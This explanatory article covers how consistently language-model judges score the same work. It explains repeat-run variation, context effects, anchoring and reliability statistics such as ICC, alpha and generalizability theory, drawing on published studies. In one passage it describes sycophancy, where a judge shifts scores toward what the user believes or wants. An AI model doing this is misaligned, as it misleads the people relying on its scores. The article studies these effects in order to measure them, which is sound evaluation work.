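# How Consistently Language Models Score the Same Work in Different Conversations

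## What does it mean for a language model to rate consistently?

Schools, companies and AI laboratories use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to score essays, exam answers and the output of other models. Educational testers have long asked whether a human marker would give the same essay the same mark twice. The same question applies to language models, but a model can also be given the same essay in the middle of very different conversations.

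Suppose a teacher asks a model to score the same essay from 1 to 10 on three different days. On Monday the teacher sends only the scoring instructions and the essay, and the model gives it a 6. On Tuesday the essay follows ten weak ones in the same conversation, and the model gives it a 7. On Wednesday the teacher repeats Monday's request in a new conversation but adds "I'd give it a 9", and the model gives it an 8. If the essay has one right score, at least two of these scores are wrong. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the weak essays and the teacher's remark changed the model's rating, or whether it would have returned 6, 7 and 8 if the teacher had sent Monday's request three times.

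The *item* is the fixed piece of work being scored, in this case the essay. The *conversational context* is everything the model receives besides the item and the scoring instructions, such as earlier turns, earlier scores, and remarks by the user. A *fresh session*, like Monday's, contains only the instructions and one item. *Run-to-run variation* is the difference between scores for exactly the same input, and a *context effect* is a change in an item's average score caused by a change in the context. To show that Tuesday's weak essays affected the score, the teacher would have to send each day's request many times and compare the average scores.

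### Judges and their reliability

A *large language model (LLM) judge* is a language model prompted to score, label or compare pieces of work. *Metric Match* (2026) uses the term for models that score or rank the outputs of other models, but it also fits a model that marks students' essays. Some judges give a pointwise score, which is a number for one piece of work. Others give a pairwise verdict, which names the better of two pieces or declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that pointwise scores are particularly important where the absolute level counts, as in grading against a rubric or in reward modelling. A *reward model* scores answers to provide the training signal for another model, so its errors can carry over into that model's behaviour.

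Many experiments on consistency use verdicts about which of two answers is better, and their results do not translate directly into points on a scale. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where a judge's verdicts look decisive even though the two answers' average scores hardly differ. A verdict that flips between two nearly equal answers may reflect a much smaller disturbance than a score that moves by two points.

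*Intra-rater reliability* is how closely one rater agrees with itself when it scores the same items again. *Inter-rater reliability* is how closely different raters agree with one another. Two teachers can differ by two points on every essay while each repeats their own marks exactly. But raters whose own marks vary randomly can't agree closely with anyone else's. Several coefficients measure each kind of agreement, and they differ in what they count as disagreement.

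Psychologists also distinguish kinds of reliability by what the tester repeats. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, applied two of these kinds to models choosing between safe and risky bets. *Test-retest reliability* is consistency when the same test is repeated, so they presented each choice 50 times. *Parallel-forms reliability* is consistency across different versions of a test that should measure the same thing. To test this, they rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its information intact (a "50% chance" became "5 in 10 times") and in 31 more that added a sentence that should not affect the choice, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer.

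Sending Monday's essay request 50 times would be a test-retest study. *Rating Roulette* (2025) does a small version of this by running each judge three times on the same test set. Rewording the scoring instructions would create a parallel form. Tuesday's and Wednesday's requests count as parallel forms only if the ten weak essays and the teacher's remark should not affect the score, and repeated scoring cannot establish whether they should.

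Reliability also differs from *validity*, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it perfectly reliable but always wrong. A judge that gave every essay a 7 would also be perfectly consistent, but its scores would be useless. A more realistic case is position bias, some judges' tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Swapping the two answers will reveal this bias, but repeating the comparison in the same order won't. Consulting a second judge may not reveal it either, because that judge may have the same bias.

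Agreement about which essays are better is not enough either, because a judge can rank a class correctly and still mark everyone two points too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) objects that schools often replace purpose-built essay-scoring software with LLM judges based only on agreement statistics. It argues that the qualities that matter for feedback, course placement and tracking students' progress are severity (how harshly the judge marks), halo (whether an impression of one quality affects the marks for others) and stability.

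A retest can miss context effects, just as it can miss position bias. Fifty scores for the essay, each given after the same ten weak essays, might agree closely and all be about a point above the fresh-session average. Detecting this requires changing the context. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a version of this test in which people rate the same set of things in two blocks, with the order either kept or changed. If earlier items influence later ratings, the two sets of ratings should differ more when the order changes.

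### Retesting a model and retesting a person

A person who marks the same essay twice may recognise it and simply repeat the old mark, which makes their judgment look more consistent than it is. The marker may also have changed in between. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes raters who keep modifying their inner criteria because of fatigue or practice. *The Potential Dual Effect of Context Effects and Score Level Effects* (Paden, 1986), a report published by the American testing organisation ETS, proposes an index called "essay score change" for the combined influence of the surroundings in which a marker rereads an essay and the score it received before.

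In a fresh session a language model has neither the memory nor the fatigue. Its score can still vary, and the reason lies in how it produces text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, explain, it computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text that precedes it:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

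Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose that after Monday's request the probabilities are 0.15 for a 5, 0.50 for a 6 and 0.35 for a 7. Random draws will give scores that vary from run to run and average 6.2, while greedy decoding should in principle give a 6 every time. If a remark in the conversation changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, the average rises only to 6.5, but the greedy score jumps from 6 to 7. Run-to-run variation therefore comes from different draws from the same distribution, while a context effect is a change in the distribution. A single score may exaggerate that change or miss it. If the judge writes a comment before the score, the score also depends on the comment, so two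 runs with different comments can end in different scores.

Within a conversation, the model has the earlier turns only because it receives them again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies now offer ways to store a conversation on their own servers, but the earlier turns are still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for them again. By the time the essay comes up on Tuesday, the input contains the ten weak essays and whatever the model wrote about them, whereas a human marker would have only a fading impression of the first few.

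Anthropic notes that the earlier replies in a conversation history need not have come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore control a model's apparent past scores more precisely than a human marker's, by writing one history in which the model gave the essay a 3 and another in which it gave an 8, then comparing what follows.

A new chat can still draw on earlier conversations, however. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory across conversations is on by default in the Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that even a temporary chat can use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized". If a teacher once told the assistant to mark generously, that instruction may still affect its scores weeks later. The provider may also have updated the model between Monday and Wednesday, in which case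 a retest compares two different raters. Stanford AIMS Lab counts such version drift among the sources of inconsistency in AI evaluation.

### Assimilation, contrast, anchoring and sycophancy

Researchers who study human judgment have names for two ways that context can shift a score. *Assimilation* moves a score towards what came before, so an essay read after ten weak ones gets a lower mark than it should. *Contrast* moves the score away from what came before, so the same essay looks better by comparison and gets a higher mark than it should. If Tuesday's 7 was not due to chance, it would be an example of contrast.

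Human raters show both contrast and assimilation. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, found contrast in both directions when 61 clinicians scored videos of first-year doctors at work, in varied orders. A good performance averaged 5.01 when it followed a poor one and 4.36 when nothing had biased the viewers beforehand. A borderline performance fell from 3.55 to 2.96 when it followed a good one. Zhao and colleagues found assimilation in the marks that 88 raters gave to 67,500 essays in a Chinese university entrance examination. They measured what came before as the share of high marks among the rater's previous nine. The system had distributed the essays at random, so a run of good essays did not predict the quality of the next. They note that most earlier essay studies, which found contrast, were experiments with untrained raters and few essays, and they cite the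 suggestion that professionals mark in a partly automatic way that favours assimilation. If so, the direction of the effect depends on how the rater works, and there is no obvious way to predict it for a language model without testing.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a numeric judgment to shift toward a number seen beforehand. In the standard demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

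The anchor can also come from the subject's own work. In the same article, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order, where the first few steps give larger results. The correct answer is 40,320. A judge that has its own earlier score in the conversation is in a similar position.

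*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. It is easy to confuse with anchoring, because "I'd give it a 9" contains both an opinion and a number. Telling them apart requires one trial with praise but no number and another with a 9 that is unrelated to the essay. Tuesday's conversation is also ambiguous. If the ten weak essays appear with their scores, all 3s and 4s, the numbers may lower the next score while the essays themselves raise it.

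Any of these effects may be a *common shift*, which moves all items by the same amount, or an *item-specific shift*, which moves some more than others. For example, two essays might average 6.2 and 6.6 in fresh sessions. If the context adds a point to both, the second stays ahead, but if the user has praised the first and only its average rises, to 7.2, the order reverses.

### When context should change a score

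Not every change of score is a fault. Models can learn a task from instructions and examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which Ye and colleagues describe as in-context learning. A judge needs this ability to follow a rubric, and one that ignored everything around the essay would be useless. Mikaelson and colleagues similarly accept that different attitudes to risk may suit different contexts, although behaviour that varies with context is harder to predict from a test.

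What separates proper influence from error is whether the context carries information about the item or about the standard. Let $r$ be the score that a fully competent rater would give when applying the standard the user intends. A piece of context $c$ is irrelevant if, once the rater has the item and the instructions, $c$ makes no difference to the probabilities of $r$:

$$P(r \mid \text{item}, \text{instructions}, c) = P(r \mid \text{item}, \text{instructions})$$

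If the two sides differ, the context is informative and the score may rightly change. Context can give information about the item, such as a note that the second paragraph comes word for word from an encyclopedia, or about the standard, such as a calibrated example of another essay that an examination board gave a 6. A number from a wheel of fortune gives no information about either. Even informative context justifies only a shift of the right size, and a judge that began to give nearly everything a 6 after seeing the board's example would be misusing it.

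On this test, whether the shift on Tuesday is an error depends on the teacher's instructions. If they spell out what earns a 6 and what earns a 7, the ten weak essays are irrelevant to the score and the shift is an error. But if the teacher only asked for a score from 1 to 10, the judge can use those essays to gauge what the class is capable of, as a teacher who marks on a curve would want. Vague instructions make it hard to call any particular shift a mistake.

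It is harder still to decide whether the judge should use the teacher's 9. Teachers often know things about an essay that a model does not, so the remark may well be evidence of quality. Whether to use it depends on what the score is for. Suppose the teacher wants a second opinion to average with their own. Averaging the teacher's 9 with Monday's 6 gives 7.5, but averaging it with Wednesday's 8 gives 8.5, because the teacher's view has already raised the 8 and is counted twice. The 8 also seems to confirm the teacher's mark, since the two are one point apart instead of three, but that agreement partly reflects the teacher's own opinion. If the score is meant to be independent, the judge should therefore leave out the user's opinion, even when it is well informed.

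Experimenters can make the user's opinion uninformative by choosing it at random, attaching a 9 to the essay in half of the runs and a 3 in the other half. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, who watched the wheel spin, the model can't know the number is random. Such remarks often do carry information in ordinary use, so being influenced by one isn't necessarily an error. This objection is much weaker when the instructions tell the model to score the essay independently of the user's view. The average score should then be the same after a 9 as after a 3, and any gap between the two averages is user influence that the instructions ruled out.

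## How is a rater's agreement with itself calculated?

Statisticians use several coefficients to measure a rater's agreement with itself, and for the same set of scores, one may show perfect agreement while another shows poor agreement. Whether a judge agrees with itself depends on what the scores are for. If a user's praise raises every essay's score by one point, the ranking doesn't change, so a teacher who only wants to find the three best essays is unaffected. But a student who needs a 7 may pass because of the praise.

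### Consistency and absolute agreement

Suppose a model gives five essays scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in a fresh session. In a second conversation, the user first praises the whole class, and the model gives the same essays 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets is 1.0, because it measures only how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It would also be 1.0 if the second set were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, where the gaps between essays are twice as large.

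The *intraclass correlation (ICC)* is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far essay $i$ truly lies above or below it, $b_j$ is what context $j$ adds to every essay, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Each of the last three parts has a variance, and the two main versions of the ICC differ in whether the variance of $b_j$, the common shift, counts as disagreement:

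$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{context}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

To estimate them from $n$ essays scored once in each of $k$ contexts, a researcher calculates three "mean squares". $MS_{\text{item}}$ is $k$ times the variance of the essays' averages, $MS_{\text{context}}$ is $n$ times the variance of the contexts' averages, and $MS_{\text{error}}$ measures the variation that neither set of averages explains. Then:

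$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_{\text{item}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{item}} + (k-1)MS_{\text{error}}}$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{MS_{\text{item}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{item}} + (k-1)MS_{\text{error}} + \frac{k}{n}(MS_{\text{context}} - MS_{\text{error}})}$$

In the example, the essays' averages run from 4.5 to 8.5 and have a variance of 2.5, so $MS_{\text{item}}$ is 5. The contexts' averages are 6 and 7, with a variance of 0.5, so $MS_{\text{context}}$ is 2.5. No other variation remains, so $MS_{\text{error}}$ is 0. The consistency ICC is 5/5, or 1.0, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. If the praise had added two points to every essay's score, $MS_{\text{context}}$ would be 10. The consistency ICC would still be 1.0, but the absolute-agreement ICC would fall to 5/9, or 0.56.

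Now suppose the user praises only the weakest essay, and its score rises from 4 to 9 while the others stay the same. The class average again rises by one point, but this item-specific shift puts the weakest essay at the top, and the correlation and both ICCs fall to zero.

Consistency is enough for ranking, but absolute agreement matters when someone compares the scores with a fixed cut-off, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains for ratings of attractiveness. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the absolute version for LLM judges because it studies the scores themselves, not just their order. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both. If the two are nearly equal, there is little or no common shift. If consistency is clearly higher, the researcher should report both values.

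A published ICC may also describe an average of several scores rather than a single score. *Metric Match* lists separate formulas for the two cases. In the example with the one-point shift, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.83 for a single score but 0.91 for the average of an essay's two scores. The higher figure doesn't apply to a teacher who will ask the model to score each essay only once.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the standard error of measurement

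*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numeric scores, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same item. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool. With the one-point shift, $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 5, so alpha is 0.80. With the two-point shift, $D_o$ is 4 and $D_e$ is 6.67, so alpha is 0.40. A common shift therefore lowers alpha, as it does the absolute-agreement ICC.

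| What the praise does | Change in average | Correlation | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point to every essay | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Adds 2 points to every essay | +2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Adds 5 points to the weakest essay only | +1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Alpha's main advantage is its flexibility. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, it accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing scores and works for labels as well as numbers, because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two verdicts. It therefore suits a judge that returns categories or sometimes fails to return a readable score. But the choice of distance has a large effect, so an alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used. If any two different scores count as equally far apart, as they would for unordered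 labels, the one-point shift gives an alpha of about −0.10 instead of 0.80, because no essay got the same score twice.

None of these coefficients is in points, so none of them tells a student how far a 6 might be off. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) does:

$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

Here $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the errors are roughly normal, about 95% of scores lie within two SEMs of the essay's long-run average. With the one-point shift, the estimated variances are 2.5 for essays and 0.5 for contexts, so $\sigma_X$ is 1.73, and a reliability of 0.83 gives an SEM of 0.71 points. With the two-point shift, the SEM is 1.41 points. Using the consistency ICC in the formula would give an SEM of zero in both cases, even though every score changed. For a pass mark, the formula needs a reliability that counts common shifts as error.

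### Why a coefficient does not describe the judge alone

The ICC and alpha both compare error with the differences between items, so their values also depend on which items the researcher picked. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In a mixed class where the essays' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the judge's reliability is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.25), or 0.90. In a selective class where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the judge's reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50. The judge is equally precise in both classes, with an SEM of 0.5 points.

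This makes universal thresholds doubtful, and the thresholds in use also differ. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies Koo and Li's guideline, under which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* uses Cicchetti's cut-offs of 0.40 for fair, 0.60 for good and 0.75 for excellent. An ICC of 0.76 is therefore good under Koo and Li's guideline but excellent under Cicchetti's. For Krippendorff's alpha, *Rating Roulette* takes 0.8 as the accepted mark of good agreement, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses 0.667 as the conventional minimum.

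Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how much of a coefficient comes from the items. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer against a list of ten points and returned a yes or no for each, which gave the answer a total from 0 to 10. Its output was readable for 180 answers. Zhu calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which measures how far the verdicts on different points rise and fall together:

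$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of points on the checklist, $p_j$ is the share of answers credited with point $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the totals. KR-20 is attractive because it requires neither a second run nor correct verdicts to compare against. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong and had a KR-20 of 0.5223. A fully correct set of verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231.

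The near-tie is partly a coincidence. The judge's errors clustered within particular questions and answers, and Zhu found that independent errors at the same rates would have given about 0.47. But in simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality still moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 10% error rate got 0.451, and another with a 20% error rate got 0.457 on a more varied set of answers. Two indices meant for pass marks were also too low for the error-free verdicts. One ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85, although every pass-or-fail decision was correct. Zhu recommends also calculating each coefficient on the correct verdicts, where they exist, and reporting the spread of the answers beside it.

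Running the judge again does not show whether its scores are any good. A judge that scored essays purely by their length would give each essay the same score every time, and its correlation, ICCs and alpha would all be 1.0. In an earlier pilot by Zhu, the judge scored 20 answers twice without changing a single score, and Zhu points out that the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would be the same however good or bad the judge was. Current models can come close to 1.0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus reached an alpha of 0.998 over three runs on the same bar-exam answers, with random sampling turned off. If a judge gives every essay a 7, the coefficients are undefined, because the numerator and denominator of each are both zero.

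A school that uses a judge also has to choose one phrasing of the rubric, and retesting with that phrasing cannot show how much the choice affects the scores. Zhu proposes having the judge score the same answers under several paraphrases, which serve as parallel forms. In a simulation of 200 such studies, each with 210 answers and three paraphrases, the judge never varied under a fixed phrasing, so ordinary retesting would have given 1.000. The paraphrase studies averaged 0.865, but the middle 90% ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 because three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate. Zhu did not run the paraphrase study on a real judge, so these figures show what the method can detect but do not measure how sensitive Claude is to wording.

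### Generalizability theory

With one score per essay in each context, the ICC cannot separate an item-specific shift from run-to-run variation, because both are included in $e_{ij}$. *Generalizability theory* can separate them when each essay is scored more than once in each context. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) used it in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* to compare two human raters with seven language models on 120 essays in Chinese. They chose it because classical methods put all error into a single term and cannot distinguish a harsh rater from an unusual task.

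For a judge that scores every item several times in each of several contexts, the score splits into a part for the item, a part for the context, a part for their combination (the *interaction*) and a part for the run:

$$X_{icr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_c + \nu_{ic} + \varepsilon_{icr}$$

The context part is the common shift, and the interaction is the item-specific shift. Since these parts are independent, their variances add up.

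Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, describe two phases. A *generalizability study* estimates the variances from data. A *decision study* then uses them to predict how reliable an average would be under different plans, such as more contexts or more runs. With $n_c$ contexts and $n_r$ runs in each, the absolute coefficient, also called the dependability coefficient, is:

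$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{context}}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{context}}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_c n_r}}$$

Suppose the variances are 1.0 for item, 0.1 for context, 0.3 for the interaction and 0.2 for run. A single score then has a coefficient of 1/1.6, or 0.63. Ten runs in one context reduce only the run variance, from 0.2 to 0.02, which raises the coefficient to 1/1.42, or 0.70. Even with unlimited runs in that context, the coefficient could not exceed 1/1.4, or 0.71. Two runs in each of five contexts also use ten calls, but they divide the context and interaction variances by five as well, which raises the coefficient to 1/1.10, or 0.91.

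A researcher who made all ten runs in one context would miss this. Within a single context, the common shift is the same for every essay, so it adds nothing to the variation. The item-specific shift stays the same from run to run, so it looks like a real difference in quality between essays. The researcher would estimate an item variance of 1.3 and a run variance of 0.2, and report a reliability of 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, for a single score, when the true figure across contexts is 0.63.

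Leaving $\sigma^2_{\text{context}}$ out of the formula gives the *generalizability coefficient*, which ignores common shifts, as the consistency ICC does. In the example, it is 0.76 for ten runs in one context and 0.93 for the five-context plan. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* recommends the generalizability coefficient for comparing people with each other and the absolute coefficient for judging them against a fixed standard. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports both coefficients for a measure that averages the scores of seven companies' models.

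Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the same reasoning to a safety benchmark in which judges decide whether an answer is safe or unsafe. Messing measured error in the overall safety rate, not in each answer's score, so differences between answers also counted as error. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in that rate, disagreements between judges about particular answers for another 16.7%, and repeated calls for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. Five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. These results show that repeating a call can be the least useful way to spend a budget, but the percentages do not carry over to context effects,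 because Messing varied judges, prompts and temperature (how randomly a model picks its words), not earlier turns in a conversation.

The calculation depends on how the researcher chooses the contexts. Rocha and colleagues distinguish *random* facets, whose values are sampled from a larger population, from *fixed* ones, whose values are the only ones of interest. Dividing the context variance by five makes sense if the five contexts are a fair sample of the conversations in which the judge will work. A school that will only use fresh sessions has no reason to average in four conversations full of praise. If all five contexts contain praise, any effect they share on the scores becomes part of the overall average $\mu$, and no coefficient can reveal it.

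In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found shared errors of this kind when they compared 16 models' ratings of mathematics lesson transcripts with how much the teachers' pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining several models made the ratings match learning less well. Averaging removes errors that differ between raters or contexts but preserves those they share.

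### The graded response model

All the methods above that use squared differences treat the step from a 5 to a 6 as equal to the step from an 8 to a 9. But a judge may require a much larger increase in quality for the second step. The *graded response model*, from educational testing theory, drops the assumption of equal steps. It gives each item a hidden quality and each version of the judge a set of thresholds that the quality must pass to reach each higher score.

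Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted the model to seven judges. In their approach, the probability that item $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ of the prompt is:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-d_p(\theta_j - t_{pk})\right)}$$

The quality $\theta_j$ is the same under every version of the prompt. The threshold $t_{pk}$ is the quality at which an item has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, and the discrimination $d_p$ is how sharply that chance rises with quality near the threshold. If an essay has a quality of 0.5, and a version of the prompt has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.7 for a score of 7, the essay has a 40% chance of scoring at least 7. If the threshold drops to 0.3, the chance rises to 60%.

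Choi and colleagues varied only the wording of the prompt, but $p$ could also stand for the conversational context. Praise that made the judge more lenient towards every essay would then appear as lower thresholds. Scores would not necessarily all rise by the same amount, because an essay just below a threshold crosses it more easily than one far below. Praise for a single essay fits the model badly, because the thresholds apply to all essays and the model assumes that each essay's quality stays the same.

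Choi and colleagues' first diagnostic phase tests whether the judge is stable, without using any human scores. They compared each original prompt with three altered copies, which had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. For each copy they grouped the items by score and measured how much the estimated quality varied within the groups. *Prompt consistency* is the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions, divided by its mean, and should be below 0.1. The phase also calculates *marginal reliability*, the share of variation in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates:

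$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \text{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

Here $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of item $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The threshold is 0.7. None of the seven judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met both standards on every criterion. When they scored images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, far outside the limit.

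The prompt-consistency figure does not detect a shift that affects every item's score equally. If a typing error added exactly one point to every item, the same items would still be grouped together under a different score, and the figure would not change. To find such a shift, a researcher has to compare the thresholds or the average scores.

Marginal reliability depends on how much the items differ, which is the same weakness Zhu found in other coefficients. Choi and colleagues take a low value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu disputes this, and some of Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. When GPT-4o rated how natural dialogues sounded, its marginal reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The model was the same in both cases, so a fundamental lack of capability can't explain the low value.

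Judges that pass the first phase go on to a second, in which Choi and colleagues compare them with human raters. For the judge and for the humans, they estimate the difference in quality between the items that got the highest score and those that got the lowest, then divide the judge's difference by the humans'. They also measure how far the judge's whole distribution of estimated qualities lies from the humans'. The ratio was above 1 for nearly every judge and task. For text, the judges' estimates still rose with the human scores, which suggests that the judges used the scale differently from the humans but recognised similar qualities. For some image tasks, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, so the judges may have been rating something else.

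## How much do scores vary when the conversation is identical?

Variation between runs of an identical conversation is the baseline for measuring any effect of context. Published estimates differ widely. Within three runs, some judges change their verdict on more than a third of items, while others repeat nearly every score.

### Low and high estimates

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier sent each prompt three times to each of three open-weight models: Llama 3.1, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen 3. In one task, SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, MT-Bench, they judged which of two chatbots handled a conversation better, with ties allowed. Both tasks produce labels, not numeric scores. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each task and, for SummaC, the models' accuracy against human labels.

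| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

How often two runs agree at an alpha of 0.33 depends on how often the judge uses each label. If Llama called half of the summaries consistent, two runs would agree on about 66% of the summaries, compared with 50% by chance. If it called 90% of them consistent, the same alpha would mean 88% agreement, compared with 82% by chance. On MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Extra runs did not noticeably change the alphas. On SummaC, neither did adding worked examples to the prompt or asking the model to reason step by step.

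Majority voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching off sampling, so that the model always picks the most likely token, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that eliminating variation hurts performance, but no model's drop was larger than its own standard deviation between runs, which was 2.06 points for Llama, 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.32 for Qwen 3. The clearer disadvantage of switching off sampling is that voting can no longer improve accuracy, since every vote would be the same.

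The third task, SummEval, is closest to ordinary marking, because the judge scores summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The two newer models' repeated scores agreed well on coherence and factual consistency, but very poorly on fluency. The low alpha for fluency does not necessarily mean large disagreements, because even small ones can produce a low alpha when the items differ little, and nearly all the summaries may have read smoothly.

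Other researchers have found much higher stability. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 sentences completed by other models and scored each from 0 to 10 on how free it was of harmful or deceptive attitudes. Over three runs at temperature 0, 94% of the sentences got the same score every time, and the ICC was 0.977. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), GPT-4.1 read comments about a game from about 10,000 baseball fans and estimated the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given it. Any two of the three runs matched exactly on 87% of the responses and came within one point on 99.9%. But the estimates averaged about one point lower than the fans' own ratings.

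### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of items. The 100 sentences that Claude Haiku scored included roughly equal numbers with low, middling and high scores. Yagubyan, in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, instead chose pairs of answers that were all good, with average scores of about 9.3 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer 50 times at temperature 1, and their ICCs were only 0.58 and 0.77. Yet an answer's scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. The baseball fans' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and if the answers had differed by that much, the same noise would have given a much higher reliability:

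$$\frac{2.4^2}{2.4^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.94$$

This is an illustration, not a prediction. Scores near 9.3 have little room to rise, so the noise might be larger for mediocre answers.

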